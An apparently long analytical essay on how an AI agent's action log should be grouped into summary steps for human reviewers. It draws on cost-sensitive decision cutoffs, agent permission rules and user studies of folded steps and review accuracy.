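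Merging actions of different kinds can itself do harm. One line can describe three reads by using the verb once and listing what was read. But a short phrase that covers saving a spreadsheet, opening it to anyone with the link and sending a message has to name the purpose and leave out the means, as "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" does. The Claude Code dispute contains little evidence about this kind of merge, since the groups consisted of reads and searches.

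A few participants thought a bare count was useless. One asked why the tool didn't just show a spinning symbol if the line wasn't going to name the files. Cherny answered that the team didn't want to hide everything, because users should have some understanding of what the model is doing. He thought better models might justify hiding more, but said, "I don't think we're there yet." These critics were right that a count doesn't help anyone redirect the agent, but it does show that there is something to open.

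### Tangled changes in code review

Software developers have a similar problem when they review a colleague's change before it enters a shared program. Sometimes the change mixes unrelated edits, such as a bug fix and a reorganisation of another part of the code, which researchers call a tangled change. Splitting it into separate changes resembles adding a boundary between two operations.

In *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (2019), Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 28 developers, both professionals and graduate students, reviewed code changes that were either tangled or divided into coherent parts. Reviewers of the divided changes reported fewer false positives and looked for more context in the surrounding code. But they did not find more real defects or understand the reasons for the changes any better.

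The null result on defects is some evidence against smaller steps, because the case for them is based on the expectation that people will overlook an operation when it shares a step with another. With 28 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also left the main argument for smaller steps largely untested, because a tangled change still contains every line of code. The reviewers had to sort out two purposes, but they could see all the work, whereas someone reading the summary step "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" can't see everything the agent did.

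A closer parallel is the fuller description "Enter the totals, open the file to anyone with the link and email it to accounts". This line runs three actions together, but it includes everything important. The experiment gives some reason to think reviewers would cope with it, which fits the complaints about Claude Code. In both cases, losing content looks more serious than grouping steps. Splitting does reduce false reports, though, which would save time for a reviewer who otherwise stops an agent over something harmless.

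### What most users prefer

Cherny replied to the critics that Anthropic had used the new display internally for more than a month before releasing it, and that this had "resulted in an experience that most users preferred." If so, the critics in the thread were a minority, and verbose mode was a reasonable way to accommodate them. Some participants did want less output, including one who wanted the option to hide all the code Claude writes and see only things like plans, decisions and questions. Even steinnes, who missed having the file names, wrote, "I must be in the minority."

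Cherny gave no figures and didn't explain how the team had established the preference or which users he meant. A trial inside Anthropic would mostly reflect people who know the product unusually well, and he noted in the same post that the team could no longer design for itself. The critics had no better numbers, since the 574 points on Hacker News and 184 reactions on GitHub show that many people cared, but not what share of users they represent.

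Preference is also a weak test of a display that leaves things out. People can judge whether a short list is pleasant to read, but they can't tell how often it omits something without seeing the longer list. Users can easily complain about too many lines, but those who see too few may be content until something goes wrong, or may blame themselves. One participant had thought they were "the only person going crazy" when the file names vanished, and suggested a temporary message explaining how to get them back.

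The same difficulty affects data on use. In a later exchange about Claude Code's display of the model's reasoning, Cherny wrote that the program now hid it "since most people don't look at it". Hiding the reasoning also made responses faster, and users could restore it with a setting. But information that is valuable once in 1,000 runs will look unused in nearly all of them. Tangermann's *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models* relays a Bloomberg report that some developers at workshops in London complained that the reasoning no longer appeared. Like the thread, the report shows that some people missed it, but not how many.

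A better test would randomly assign new users to a display with counts or a display with names, since existing users already have habits. It would record how many changed the setting, but this alone would be weak evidence of preference because people often keep a default. The more important measures would be how soon users interrupted an agent that had opened the wrong file, how much work they threw away, and how many of the unsuitable file reads planted by researchers they noticed. Users could then try both displays and state a preference after learning what each had led them to miss. The results would need to be reported separately for people who watch an agent, people who return to it later and people who use a screen reader, because if most users were in the first group, the combined results could hide problems that only the other two have.

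## The case for letting the limit depend on the consequences

Complaints about long lists and complaints about short ones mostly concern different parts of a log. In the receipts task, the lines for opening messages and downloading receipts waste time, while the line for the change of access is the one people would miss if it were left out. A designer could therefore have the software merge routine actions freely and split readily around consequential ones, rather than choose fewer or more steps for the whole log. On this view, the designer's tolerance for each kind of boundary error should vary along the log.

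### The argument and its premises

The argument assumes that a false boundary does about the same harm everywhere, since an unnecessary line takes a few seconds to read whether it separates two downloads or typing a total from saving the file. The harm from a missed boundary depends on what the merged step hides. It is close to zero between the two downloads and high around the change of access. If both claims are true, no single tolerance suits every boundary. A tolerance loose enough to merge the downloads may hide action 10, and tightening it enough to expose action 10 may also give each download its own line.

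The first claim is only roughly true. A false boundary in the middle of an operation can also make a reader lose track of what the agent was doing, and some false boundaries do this more than others. But the argument only requires the harm from a false boundary to vary much less than the harm from a missed one, which ranges from none to an irreversible loss.

People who build agents already rank actions by their possible consequences, which supports the second claim. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, about an agent that worked in a web browser, describes a policy that sorted tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easy the result would be to reverse. In its example of buying shoes, the action that requires safeguards is the purchase, which comes after the search and the visit to the checkout page.

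*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five considerations for deciding when to interrupt an agent: whether someone can reverse the action, whether it affects outside systems or other people, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in that context. Action 10 shows why reversibility alone is too narrow a test. The user can restrict access to the file again with one click, but can't take back a copy that a stranger has already made.

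The argument also makes the empirical assumption that software can recognise a consequential action when it draws the boundaries between steps.

### When a boundary is worth its line

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a standard way to choose between two errors when one is worse than the other. The method is for programs that sort cases into classes. It applies to logs because each gap between entries either is a boundary or isn't.

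Suppose that software estimates a probability q that a certain gap is a true boundary. Let s be the cost of a false boundary and m the cost of a missed one. If the software cuts at the gap, it makes an error with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)s. If it merges the two actions, it makes an error with probability q, and the expected cost is qm. Cutting is the cheaper choice when (1 − q)s is less than qm, which is the same as

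q > s / (s + m).

When the two errors are equally harmful, the cutoff is 0.5. Elkan points out that standard learning methods implicitly use this value because their designers want to maximize the number of correct answers. As m grows, the cutoff falls, and the software should cut even where the estimated probability of a boundary is low.

Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, the bank earns 2 per cent on a legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a payment costs the bank $20 if the payment was legitimate and gains it $20 if the payment was fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $10,000 payment when the chance is above about 2 per cent.

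The cutoff can move even further in the receipts task. Suppose an extra line takes 3 seconds to read (all times are invented). If a missed boundary between the first download and the opening of the second message wastes 2 seconds, the cutoff is 3/5, so the software should cut there only if q is above 0.6. If a missed boundary just before the change of access wastes 297 seconds, the cutoff falls to 3/300, so the software should cut there if q is above 0.01.

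The figure of 297 seconds accounts for the 3 seconds it takes to read a correct line. If knowing about the change of access is worth 300 seconds, leaving out its line loses 300 seconds and saves 3, a net loss of 297. Similarly, the line between the downloads is worth 5 seconds and takes 3 to read, so leaving it out loses 2. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure such losses from different starting points by mistake. He criticises a published table of loan decisions that counts a cost to the bank for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

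The rule therefore amounts to showing a line when its value, multiplied by q, exceeds the time it takes to read, so some true boundaries shouldn't get a line. If a reviewer would gain only 2 seconds from knowing where one download ended, the software should merge the downloads even if a reference would certainly separate them.

The 300 seconds is an average over all runs, and most changes of access do no harm. If one run in 1,000 contains an unwanted change, as assumed earlier, the line would have to prevent about 83 hours' worth of damage from each unwanted change to reach that average. That is plausible for a file of salaries but not for a list of lunch receipts, so the cutoff should depend on what the file contains as well as on the kind of action.

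### One cutoff or several

Comparing a single cutoff with one that varies requires an estimate of q for each of the 11 gaps. The estimates in this table are also invented. They assume that the software has difficulty separating the change of access from the steps around it, because all of these steps help to share a spreadsheet.

| Gap | q | Cost if missed | Cutoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
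| After action 6, before the agent opens the spreadsheet | 0.90 | 2 seconds | 0.6 | Cut |
| After action 4, before the agent opens the second message | 0.40 | 2 seconds | 0.6 | Merge |
| Seven other routine gaps | 0.10 each | 2 seconds each | 0.6 | Merge |
| The gaps before and after action 10 | 0.05 each | 297 seconds each | 0.01 | Cut |

These decisions produce the four-step reference, and the expected time lost to errors is about 8 seconds. A single cutoff of 0.5 cuts only after action 6 and raises the expected loss to about 32 seconds, nearly all from the risk around action 10. Lowering the single cutoff to 0.01 avoids that risk but gives every action its own line, for an expected loss of about 27 seconds, the lowest any single cutoff can achieve.

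The advantage of varying the cutoff depends heavily on the estimates of q for the two gaps around action 10. If both were 0.3, a single cutoff of 0.2 would lose 7.7 seconds, compared with 6.7 for varying cutoffs. Varying the cutoff matters most when a consequential action seems to belong with the actions around it. When the action already stands out, one well-chosen cutoff does almost as well and is easier to explain to users.

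The calculation also treats each gap separately, although action 10 has a step to itself only if there is a boundary on both sides. The table assigns a loss of 297 seconds to each of those gaps, but the reviewer can miss the change of access only once. Counting that loss once lowers the total for the 0.5 cutoff to about 17 seconds, still twice the total for a varying cutoff. A better method would compare whole segmentations and assign losses to steps. It could also account for good descriptions, since a missed boundary does much less harm when the line for the merged step mentions the change of access.

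A cutoff of 0.01 requires accurate estimates of small probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Software with this fault might estimate q at 0.001 for the gap before action 10 and merge the actions on either side of it.

Elkan's general advice is to train a classifier in the ordinary way and consider the consequences of errors only when making the decision. An auditor and a user in a hurry could then share one set of estimates for q when summarising, but give different weights to the two errors. The consequences are also hard to know. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001) summarises work with Zadrozny on problems where consequences and probabilities both differ from case to case, and a program has to estimate both. An agent's log is such a problem, because nobody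 records how serious each action is as the agent performs it.

### A reader who stops early

The penalty of 3 seconds per line assumes that reviewers read the whole list, so an extra line only takes up their time. If a reviewer instead reads K lines and then stops, an extra line doesn't add to their reading time but pushes another line out of the part they read. The penalty s is then the value of the displaced line.

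With the estimates in the table, each boundary beside action 10 is worth 0.05 × 300, or 15 seconds. The one before the spreadsheet is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 seconds. The one between the downloads is worth 2 seconds, and each of the other seven is worth half a second. If K is 4, the list can have three boundaries, and the best three are again the ones in the reference. If K is 3, the list loses the boundary before the spreadsheet and becomes "Collect the receipts and enter the totals", "Change who can open the file" and "Send the link to accounts". If K is 2, action 10 can't have its own step, so the description of the step that contains it has to name it.

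When attention is limited, the software splits routine actions much less readily. If a new line would displace one worth 4.5 seconds, the cutoff between the two downloads rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The cutoff before the change of access rises from 0.01 to 0.015, which makes little difference. Merging routine actions leaves more attention for the lines added by splitting the others.

This works only if the displaced line is the least valuable one. A reviewer who stops partway down misses the last lines, and an agent often prepares first and sends, pays or publishes at the end. In the receipts task, someone willing to read four lines can read the whole reference. If the software splits "Collect the receipts" into two steps, that person misses the message to accounts, and with three steps they also miss the change of access. Software can avoid this by keeping the whole list within the limit or by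 putting consequential steps at the top, though reordering means the reader sees events out of sequence.

### Permission rules in current agents

Current agents already treat actions differently according to their consequences, but most of the documented rules govern whether the agent may act without asking, not how a summary of its actions is divided into steps.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes ActionGuard, a component that checks each action before the agent performs it. Developers rate each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is. The system asks the user to approve actions rated "always" and performs those rated "never" without asking. For actions rated "maybe", a language model decides whether the user needs to approve, since a click can open a menu or send a payment.

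ActionGuard governs permission, while the steps Magentic-UI displays come from the plan the user accepted at the start. Each step in that plan has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible. A user could therefore approve the change of access when it happens and later find it under a planned step called "Share the spreadsheet with accounts".

Coding agents often join several commands on one line, which a log may record as a single action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits the line at the symbols that join the commands and checks each part against its permission rules. It runs the line without asking the user only if the rules allow every part. A rule that requires approval applies if it matches any part, including a command nested inside another. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone,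 because `git status` only reads information and needs no approval. The user's approval doesn't extend to other commands the agent later joins to `npm test`.

These rules govern permission too, but one of them links permission to display. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. In Anthropic's example, the prompt contains both a description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself. A summary could follow the same principle by merging a consequential action into a step only if the line for that step names the action. Claude Code's main display makes a cruder distinction, folding reads and searches but apparently not edits.

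OpenAI recommends three levels of control to developers who build their own agents. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes sharing settings, sends a message or confirms a payment. Permission in the original request can be enough for a third group of actions, which includes uploading files and logging in to a site the user named.

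When a model returns a batch of actions, the software should run the safe ones and stop before the first that needs confirmation. If the batch contained actions 8 to 12 of the receipts task, the agent would stop after saving the file. One request may cover several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined, so the agent could ask once about opening the file and sending the link, as long as it explained both.

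This guidance also concerns permission, and the developer has to enforce it. Enforcement is harder when the agent works through scripts, which OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model. One script can combine many actions, so the permission check has to run inside the functions the script calls. If the log records only that the agent ran a script, summary software can't split that entry into separate actions.

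Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a coarser unit of approval. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the user approves a whole app and can make that approval permanent, although Codex may also ask before "sensitive or disruptive actions".

A safety system in Google's Gemini computer-use tool can classify a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. Seven policy categories can lead to these decisions, including financial transactions, communication and changes to data, and developers can ask to switch some of them off. In its sample instructions, Google tells the agent to complete all the preparation, such as writing a message, and to ask just before the final, irreversible action. These are also permission rules. Recent Gemini models also attach a short statement of intent to their actions, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." A display could use these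 statements, but they describe single actions and don't group them.

The rules differ on particular actions. Magentic-UI always asks before uploading a file, but under OpenAI's guidance the original request can count as approval for an upload. Google's sample has the agent fill in a form before it asks, but OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, so the agent has to ask earlier. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues that the right approvals differ between, say, an online bank and a news article, and that website owners should help define them so that agent companies don't have to guess. Owners know their own sites, but a shop, for example, benefits if agents treat purchases as routine and don't ask for approval.

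Asking for permission can't replace showing an action in the summary, because only someone who is present sees the request. An auditor doesn't see it, and neither does a user who chose "don't ask again" months earlier. Still, a list of actions that need permission is a useful starting point for a summary. Interrupting someone is usually more disruptive than adding a line, so an action that justifies an interruption should also justify a line, or at least a mention. An action can also deserve a line without justifying an interruption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point to decisions that affect the outcome but aren't important enough to interrupt the user, and the estimated ticket price in the aquarium task is arguably one of them.

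### Consequences that belong to several actions

Suppose an agent makes five transfers of $900 to the same account. Each transfer is consequential because it affects money, so under a rule that considers each action separately, the reviewer gets five lines. A single step would be clearer: "Sent five transfers of $900 to the same account, $4,500 in total". The five lines may contain the same facts, but the reviewer has to notice that the account is the same and add up the amounts. A reviewer who stops after two lines will think that the agent sent $1,800.

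A false boundary here does far more harm than the loss of 3 seconds, which contradicts the premise that false boundaries are about equally harmful everywhere. Permission rules can fail in the same way. If a company requires approval only for payments above $1,000, all five transfers go through without approval.

In Claude Code, for example, an agent needs no approval to change to another directory within the project, or to run a read-only command in `git`, a program that tracks versions of files. According to Anthropic, doing both on one line does require approval, because `git` can run scripts that belong to the new directory. In another example, from OpenAI's guidance, opening a web page is usually harmless, but it sends private data to someone else if the agent has put that data into the page's address.

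Software therefore has to rate proposed steps as well as single actions. For example, it could add up payments to one recipient or check whether the agent is sending data it read earlier. If a group of actions has an effect that none of them has alone, they belong in one step, and the summary line for that step should name the combined effect.

This still doesn't help if the agent does other work between the transfers. A step contains only consecutive actions, so a step that held all five transfers would also contain the unrelated work. The software would have to report the $4,500 separately from the list of steps.

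### A harmless read that signals a mistake

Reading a file changes nothing, so a rule based on an action's direct consequences will usually merge several reads into one step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists reading files among the reversible actions that generally need no approval, and Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking. But the programmers who objected to "Read 3 files" had used the file names to catch agents that were starting in the wrong place.

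The cutting rule can allow for this if m includes the value of an early warning. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one read in 20 is of the wrong file and that a user who notices saves five minutes. Showing each file is then worth 15 seconds on average, five times as long as the line takes to read. Once the task is over, the same line may be worth almost nothing to an auditor, unless the file was private. How much a missed boundary matters therefore depends on who is reading and when, and one fixed rating for "read a file" can't reflect that.

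The software also can't easily tell which reads matter, because if it could detect that a file was the wrong one, it could stop the agent. Novelty, the last of the guide's five considerations, can partly substitute for this. A summary could show the agent's first read in an unfamiliar directory and merge later reads there. This would expose an agent that had started reading files in an unrelated project, but not one that read the wrong "payment" files in a codebase it had used all week. For cases like the second, listing the file names inside a merged step is safer than predicting which read will matter.

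### When too many actions count as consequential

Users are more likely to blame a designer for hiding a serious action than for adding a line, so designers have a reason to mark any action they are unsure about as consequential. If every line is marked, users learn nothing from the marks and have to judge each line themselves.

Even in the receipts task, many actions can end up marked. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent has to ask before it changes the sharing setting and before it sends the message, so two of the 12 actions are marked. Google's sample instructions also cover downloading files from the web and transferring user data between systems. If the mail program runs in a browser, both downloads count, and typing the totals into the spreadsheet arguably does too. Five of the 12 actions would then be marked, including the harmless downloads.

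*Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of dealing with permission requests, suggests how people may respond. The developer spent a week testing detailed rules for which commands Claude Code could run unprompted, and finally allowed all commands except a few dangerous ones. Part of the problem was that Claude Code seemed to judge joined commands as a whole, which differs from Anthropic's current description. The account also covers only one person's experience and concerns interruptions, which are harder to ignore than marks in a list.

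A limit on the number of lines helps because it forces the software to rank consequential actions instead of only marking them. If the list has room for ten lines, it stays at ten however many actions the software rates as important. The software may rate a download as consequential and still leave it out to make room for a more consequential change of access.

If an agent takes 15 serious and unrelated actions in an unusual run, a fixed limit of ten lines would force the summary to merge or omit some of them. A designer could instead set a minimum value that a step must have to get its own line, and let the list grow to fit every step that qualifies. Most lists would stay short, and an unexpectedly long one would be a reason to look more closely at the run.

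## Do reviewers open a step that has been folded up?

Software could avoid some of these choices by folding actions away instead of leaving them out. A folded step shows one line, such as "Share the spreadsheet with accounts", which the reviewer can click to see the actions inside, including the change of access. If reviewers open such steps when they need to, merging does little harm and the choice between fewer and more steps mostly disappears. But they may open a step only when something already looks wrong, in which case they won't open a merged step that looks fine.

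The idea dates back to at least 1996, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised designers of visual displays to show an overview first, let people zoom and filter, and then provide details on demand. Some recent tools for reading agent logs work this way. *Agent ATO* (2026) describes a timeline of an agent's run, where pointing at an item shows a short label such as `npm test` and clicking it opens a panel with the timing, results and command output. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends skimming many runs for patterns and then studying some closely. Both tools suit people who have set out to examine a log, but someone who only wants their receipts sent has less reason to open the details.

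### How often a reviewer would need to look inside

Take the invented figures used earlier, in which the line for the change of access takes 3 seconds to read and is worth 300 seconds on average. Suppose the software folds that line away, and the reviewer opens the step in a share p of the runs with an unwanted change. The average loss is then 300 × (1 − p) seconds per run. Folding beats a visible line only if this is less than 3 seconds, so p has to be above 0.99. For the line between the two downloads, which is worth 5 seconds, p only has to be above 0.4. (This ignores the time it takes to open a step, which is longer for someone who uses a screen reader.)

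A layered display can work well for routine actions even if reviewers don't open steps often, but they need to open consequential ones almost every time. How often reviewers open steps matters less than whether they open the right ones. Someone who opens one step in 20 may miss nothing if those steps contain all the unwanted changes, while someone who opens half the steps at random will miss about half of those changes.

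### Three summaries beside a full record

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants always had Magentic-UI's full record available next to a shorter summary. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. They all imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, or could reply that they had too little information to tell.

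Each participant used three kinds of summary, which the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. A linked text explained the answer in a short passage with underlined phrases. The third design listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. In all three, participants could click on parts of the summary to open screenshots with the relevant details highlighted.

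| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task | Times people consulted the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 8 |

The flowchart is the closest of the three designs to a list of folded steps, and people caught the fewest wrong answers with it. But the percentages represent only 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23, and each design had its own three tasks. One flowchart task asked for a link to an old version of the dog genome, while one requirements-list task asked for gyms near a museum in West Virginia. The scoring also differed, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both wrong answers shown with the linked text, but for only one of the two shown with each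 of the other designs. Some of the gap between the designs could therefore come from the tasks.

People consulted the full record 14 times in 105 judgments, and only half of the participants used its text. They consulted it most often from the requirements list, which gave the least information about what the agent had done. One participant complained that with this design the "context is very torn apart". People may be more likely to look at the detail when a summary has obvious gaps than when it is a list of steps that reads smoothly. The different tasks could also explain the pattern.

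These counts leave out clicks that opened screenshots from the summary, so people looked at more detail than the last column shows. But when several screenshots supported one point, five participants did not view all of them.

Participants also ranked the three summaries and the ordinary Magentic-UI display. The ordinary display came last for overall preference, but the eight people who ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first on average, because of its detail. People can evidently prefer not to read the detail even when they know it would help them find errors.

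### When the process looks reasonable

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical.

This is a poor test because a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer. An agent that searches for gyms, checks how far away they are and lists those within five miles has done what a careful person would do, even if it got one of the distances wrong. Merged steps can mislead reviewers in the same way, because they mostly show the plan. "Collect the receipts", "Enter the totals" and "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" look like a good way to do the job, and nothing in them would make a reviewer wonder about the file's settings.

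An outline of the process does help people find one kind of error, a missing part of the plan. In a task about hikes recommended by parents, one participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A coarse list can show such a gap at least as well as a detailed one. Another participant thought the flowchart was insufficient for finding errors unless a step rested on a wrong overall assumption.

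The mere presence of evidence reassured people too. Four participants gave it as a reason for accepting a wrong answer, and one wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A button that opens a step might similarly reassure people who don't press it, because it suggests that the software is transparent.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues gave 16 people two spreadsheet agents. One of them, PISTA, paused after each step to show an explanation and the formulas it had used. Participants said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect its reasoning. One added that, as a result, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which is a hint that being able to inspect steps may lead people to check less. People completed about the same share of the task requirements with both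 agents (53 per cent with PISTA, 50 per cent with the other). They found slightly more problems when using PISTA (2.1 per session, against 1.8), so the extra trust didn't stop them finding errors overall. But PISTA showed people its steps one at a time, rather than leaving them to open a folded line.

### Links from the summary to the record

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make the detail easier to reach. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. For four answers, they used a display much like the ordinary Magentic-UI record. For the other four, the display also included a list of requirements and assumptions, which the researchers had again written by hand. Selecting an item scrolled the record to the relevant text and screenshot.

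| Measure | Ordinary record | Record with linked list | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The fourth column gives Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. For example, confidence rose by 1.18 points and the standard deviation was about 1.3, which gives a g of 0.85 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

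With only 12 participants, the intervals leave much unsettled. The result for accuracy is compatible with anything from medium-sized harm to a large benefit from the linked list. The interval for time includes zero, so the list may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats the judgments as independent although the same 12 people made all of them.

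Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the linked list. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the linked list didn't help them catch more wrong answers in this sample. The difference came from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary record. The linked list could still have a modest benefit that this study didn't detect. If the true improvement in accuracy were four percentage points, a study would need about 1,700 independent judgments per display for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

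All 12 participants in the third study used the text of the record at some point, compared with half in the second. This is encouraging for layered displays, although the record was a main part of the screen whichever display participants used. But people who looked at the record still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Nine of them concentrated on things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and some missed an error elsewhere. A reviewer who opens "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" could likewise check the total, see that the message went to the right office and close the step without noticing another error.

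The rise in confidence may be partly due to the list's green check marks. The display ticked any requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even when it hadn't been met. Similar marks on folded steps could discourage people from opening them, even if a mark means only that the agent finished without reporting an error.

### What makes people look more closely

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied whether anything looked wrong with a coding agent's code. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, which automatic checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. The instructions warned all participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

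Participants left the silent defect in place in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified the visible failures, partly because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. Those who resolved a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said they didn't go through much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working."

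A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups were small, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39 and 40 per cent). If the effect is real, a reviewer who saw an obvious mistake in one step would open the next step, but perhaps not one further down the list.

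The code in this experiment was on the screen the whole time, so the results concern whether people examine detail they can already see. When a step is folded, they first have to decide to open it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants lost track of what an agent was doing, and this got worse when they had chosen to hide the descriptions of its actions. Seven missed quick actions, such as the agent adding items to a cart, despite watching attentively.

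A good overview can also encourage people to look further. *ReTrace* (2025) reports that when people got a structured view of a model's long written reasoning, they moved from reading it passively to exploring it. One participant called the raw text "a book without chapters". Folded steps with clear descriptions could have the same effect by showing people where to look, at least when the descriptions mention what they would want to see.

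There seems to be no published count of how often users open collapsed tool calls or folded steps in an agent's log. The closest figures are from Sabouri and colleagues, who report that 10 of their 16 participants used PISTA's explanations of steps and 6 used its display of formulas, on average about once per session or less. It isn't clear what counted as a use, since the panel presented this information at each step. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a tree that showed a model's reasoning and let users collapse its branches. Only three participants collapsed a branch after the tree was complete, mostly to review the reasoning as a whole. However, this figure covers closing detail rather than opening it, and the tree showed reasoning, not actions.

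Companies that make agents could count clicks on folded steps, but the total wouldn't show whether people had opened the right ones. A more useful experiment would plant unwanted actions inside some of the steps and measure whether people open those steps more often than harmless ones. It would also need to record whether people noticed the unwanted action after opening the step, since the results so far suggest that many would not.

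### Is grain the wrong thing to adjust?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that designers should help people navigate the detail rather than adjust how finely a display divides it. On this view, a display can have many steps or few, as long as something leads the reviewer to the actions that matter.

A study of researchers reviewing long agent runs gives this view some support. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, had 14 researchers review one run in an ordinary chat display and another in Atlas, which shows a run as a branching tree that includes options the agent considered and then postponed or rejected. The ordinary log contained the same information, but participants often couldn't find it, and *Atlas* describes the difference as "not information availability but legibility". All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. This fits with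 their usual habits, since 13 said they skimmed an agent's outputs and focused on those that seemed important, and only two said they read them from beginning to end.

These results are people's ratings of their own understanding, not counts of errors found. Such ratings need caution because, in the third Magentic-UI study, a new display raised people's confidence even when they were wrong. Atlas also changes the size of the steps. Each node in the tree covers one turn of the agent's work, and an average run had about 16 turns, so participants had a fairly short list of large steps as well as better ways to move around it. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

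The Magentic-UI studies have a similar limit. None of them varied only the number of steps displayed, so they can't show that how finely the work is divided is unimportant. In a preliminary study for PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues found that eight participants were generally happy to see the agent's work in steps. But too many small steps felt verbose and interrupted their work, and steps with too many operations were hard to interpret and verify.

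A list of requirements and assumptions also depends on what someone decides to include. For the receipts task, it might include the requirement "Accounts can open the spreadsheet", with a green tick and a link to action 10. The line is true, and a reviewer would have little reason to follow the link. They would learn of the problem only if the list also included "Anyone with the link can open the spreadsheet". Whoever writes the list has to recognise that this is worth a line, which is the same judgement needed to give action 10 its own step. Two participants in the third study worried that a list with few or no assumptions was leaving something out, but they couldn't tell from the list whether it was.

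Such a list can still do things that a list of steps can't. It doesn't have to follow the order of the log, so it could report that five scattered transfers totaled $4,500. It can also cover what the agent failed to do. In the second study, one participant ranked the requirements list first because it showed what the agent couldn't find. This is a good reason to put a short list of requirements and assumptions above the steps, but it still matters where the steps begin and end.

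Finally, these tests asked people to judge an answer to a factual question, and in the third study many checked it by repeating the search. But consequential actions often don't change the answer. In the receipts task, the totals are right and the accounts office has them, so a reviewer who asks whether the result is correct will find that it is and have no reason to open the step that made the file available to anyone with the link.

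## Do more stopping points cost reviewers time or save it?

Since many reviewers won't open a step that looks fine, software can stop the agent partway through and ask them to confirm that the work so far is right. These checks take time, and reviewers who face many of them may start agreeing without reading. But when a reviewer catches an error early, the agent has less work to redo.

### Lines to read and decisions to make

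"Review fatigue" can refer to the burden of reading, which grows with the number and length of the lines, or the burden of deciding, which grows with the number of times the software waits for an answer. A designer can change one without the other. At the assumed three seconds per line, the four-step list for the receipts task takes 12 seconds to read, and a reviewer who reads it once, at the end, makes one decision. If the agent stops after every step, the reviewer reads the same four lines but makes four decisions and has to come back to the task each time. Splitting the list into 12 lines triples the reading time without adding a decision.

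Waiting for a user's decision can also delay the work. If the agent stops after action 6 while the user is at lunch for an hour, the accounts office waits an extra hour for its totals. A finished list can go unread for that hour without delaying the task.

The end of a step is a natural place for a check because the work has usually reached a state a person can evaluate. After action 6, the reviewer can judge whether these are the right receipts. After action 5, the reviewer has little to confirm because a message is open but its receipt hasn't been downloaded. But most steps can end without a check, and a check can come mid-step if the agent is about to do something serious. So evidence that people dislike frequent prompts doesn't show that they want shorter lists of steps.

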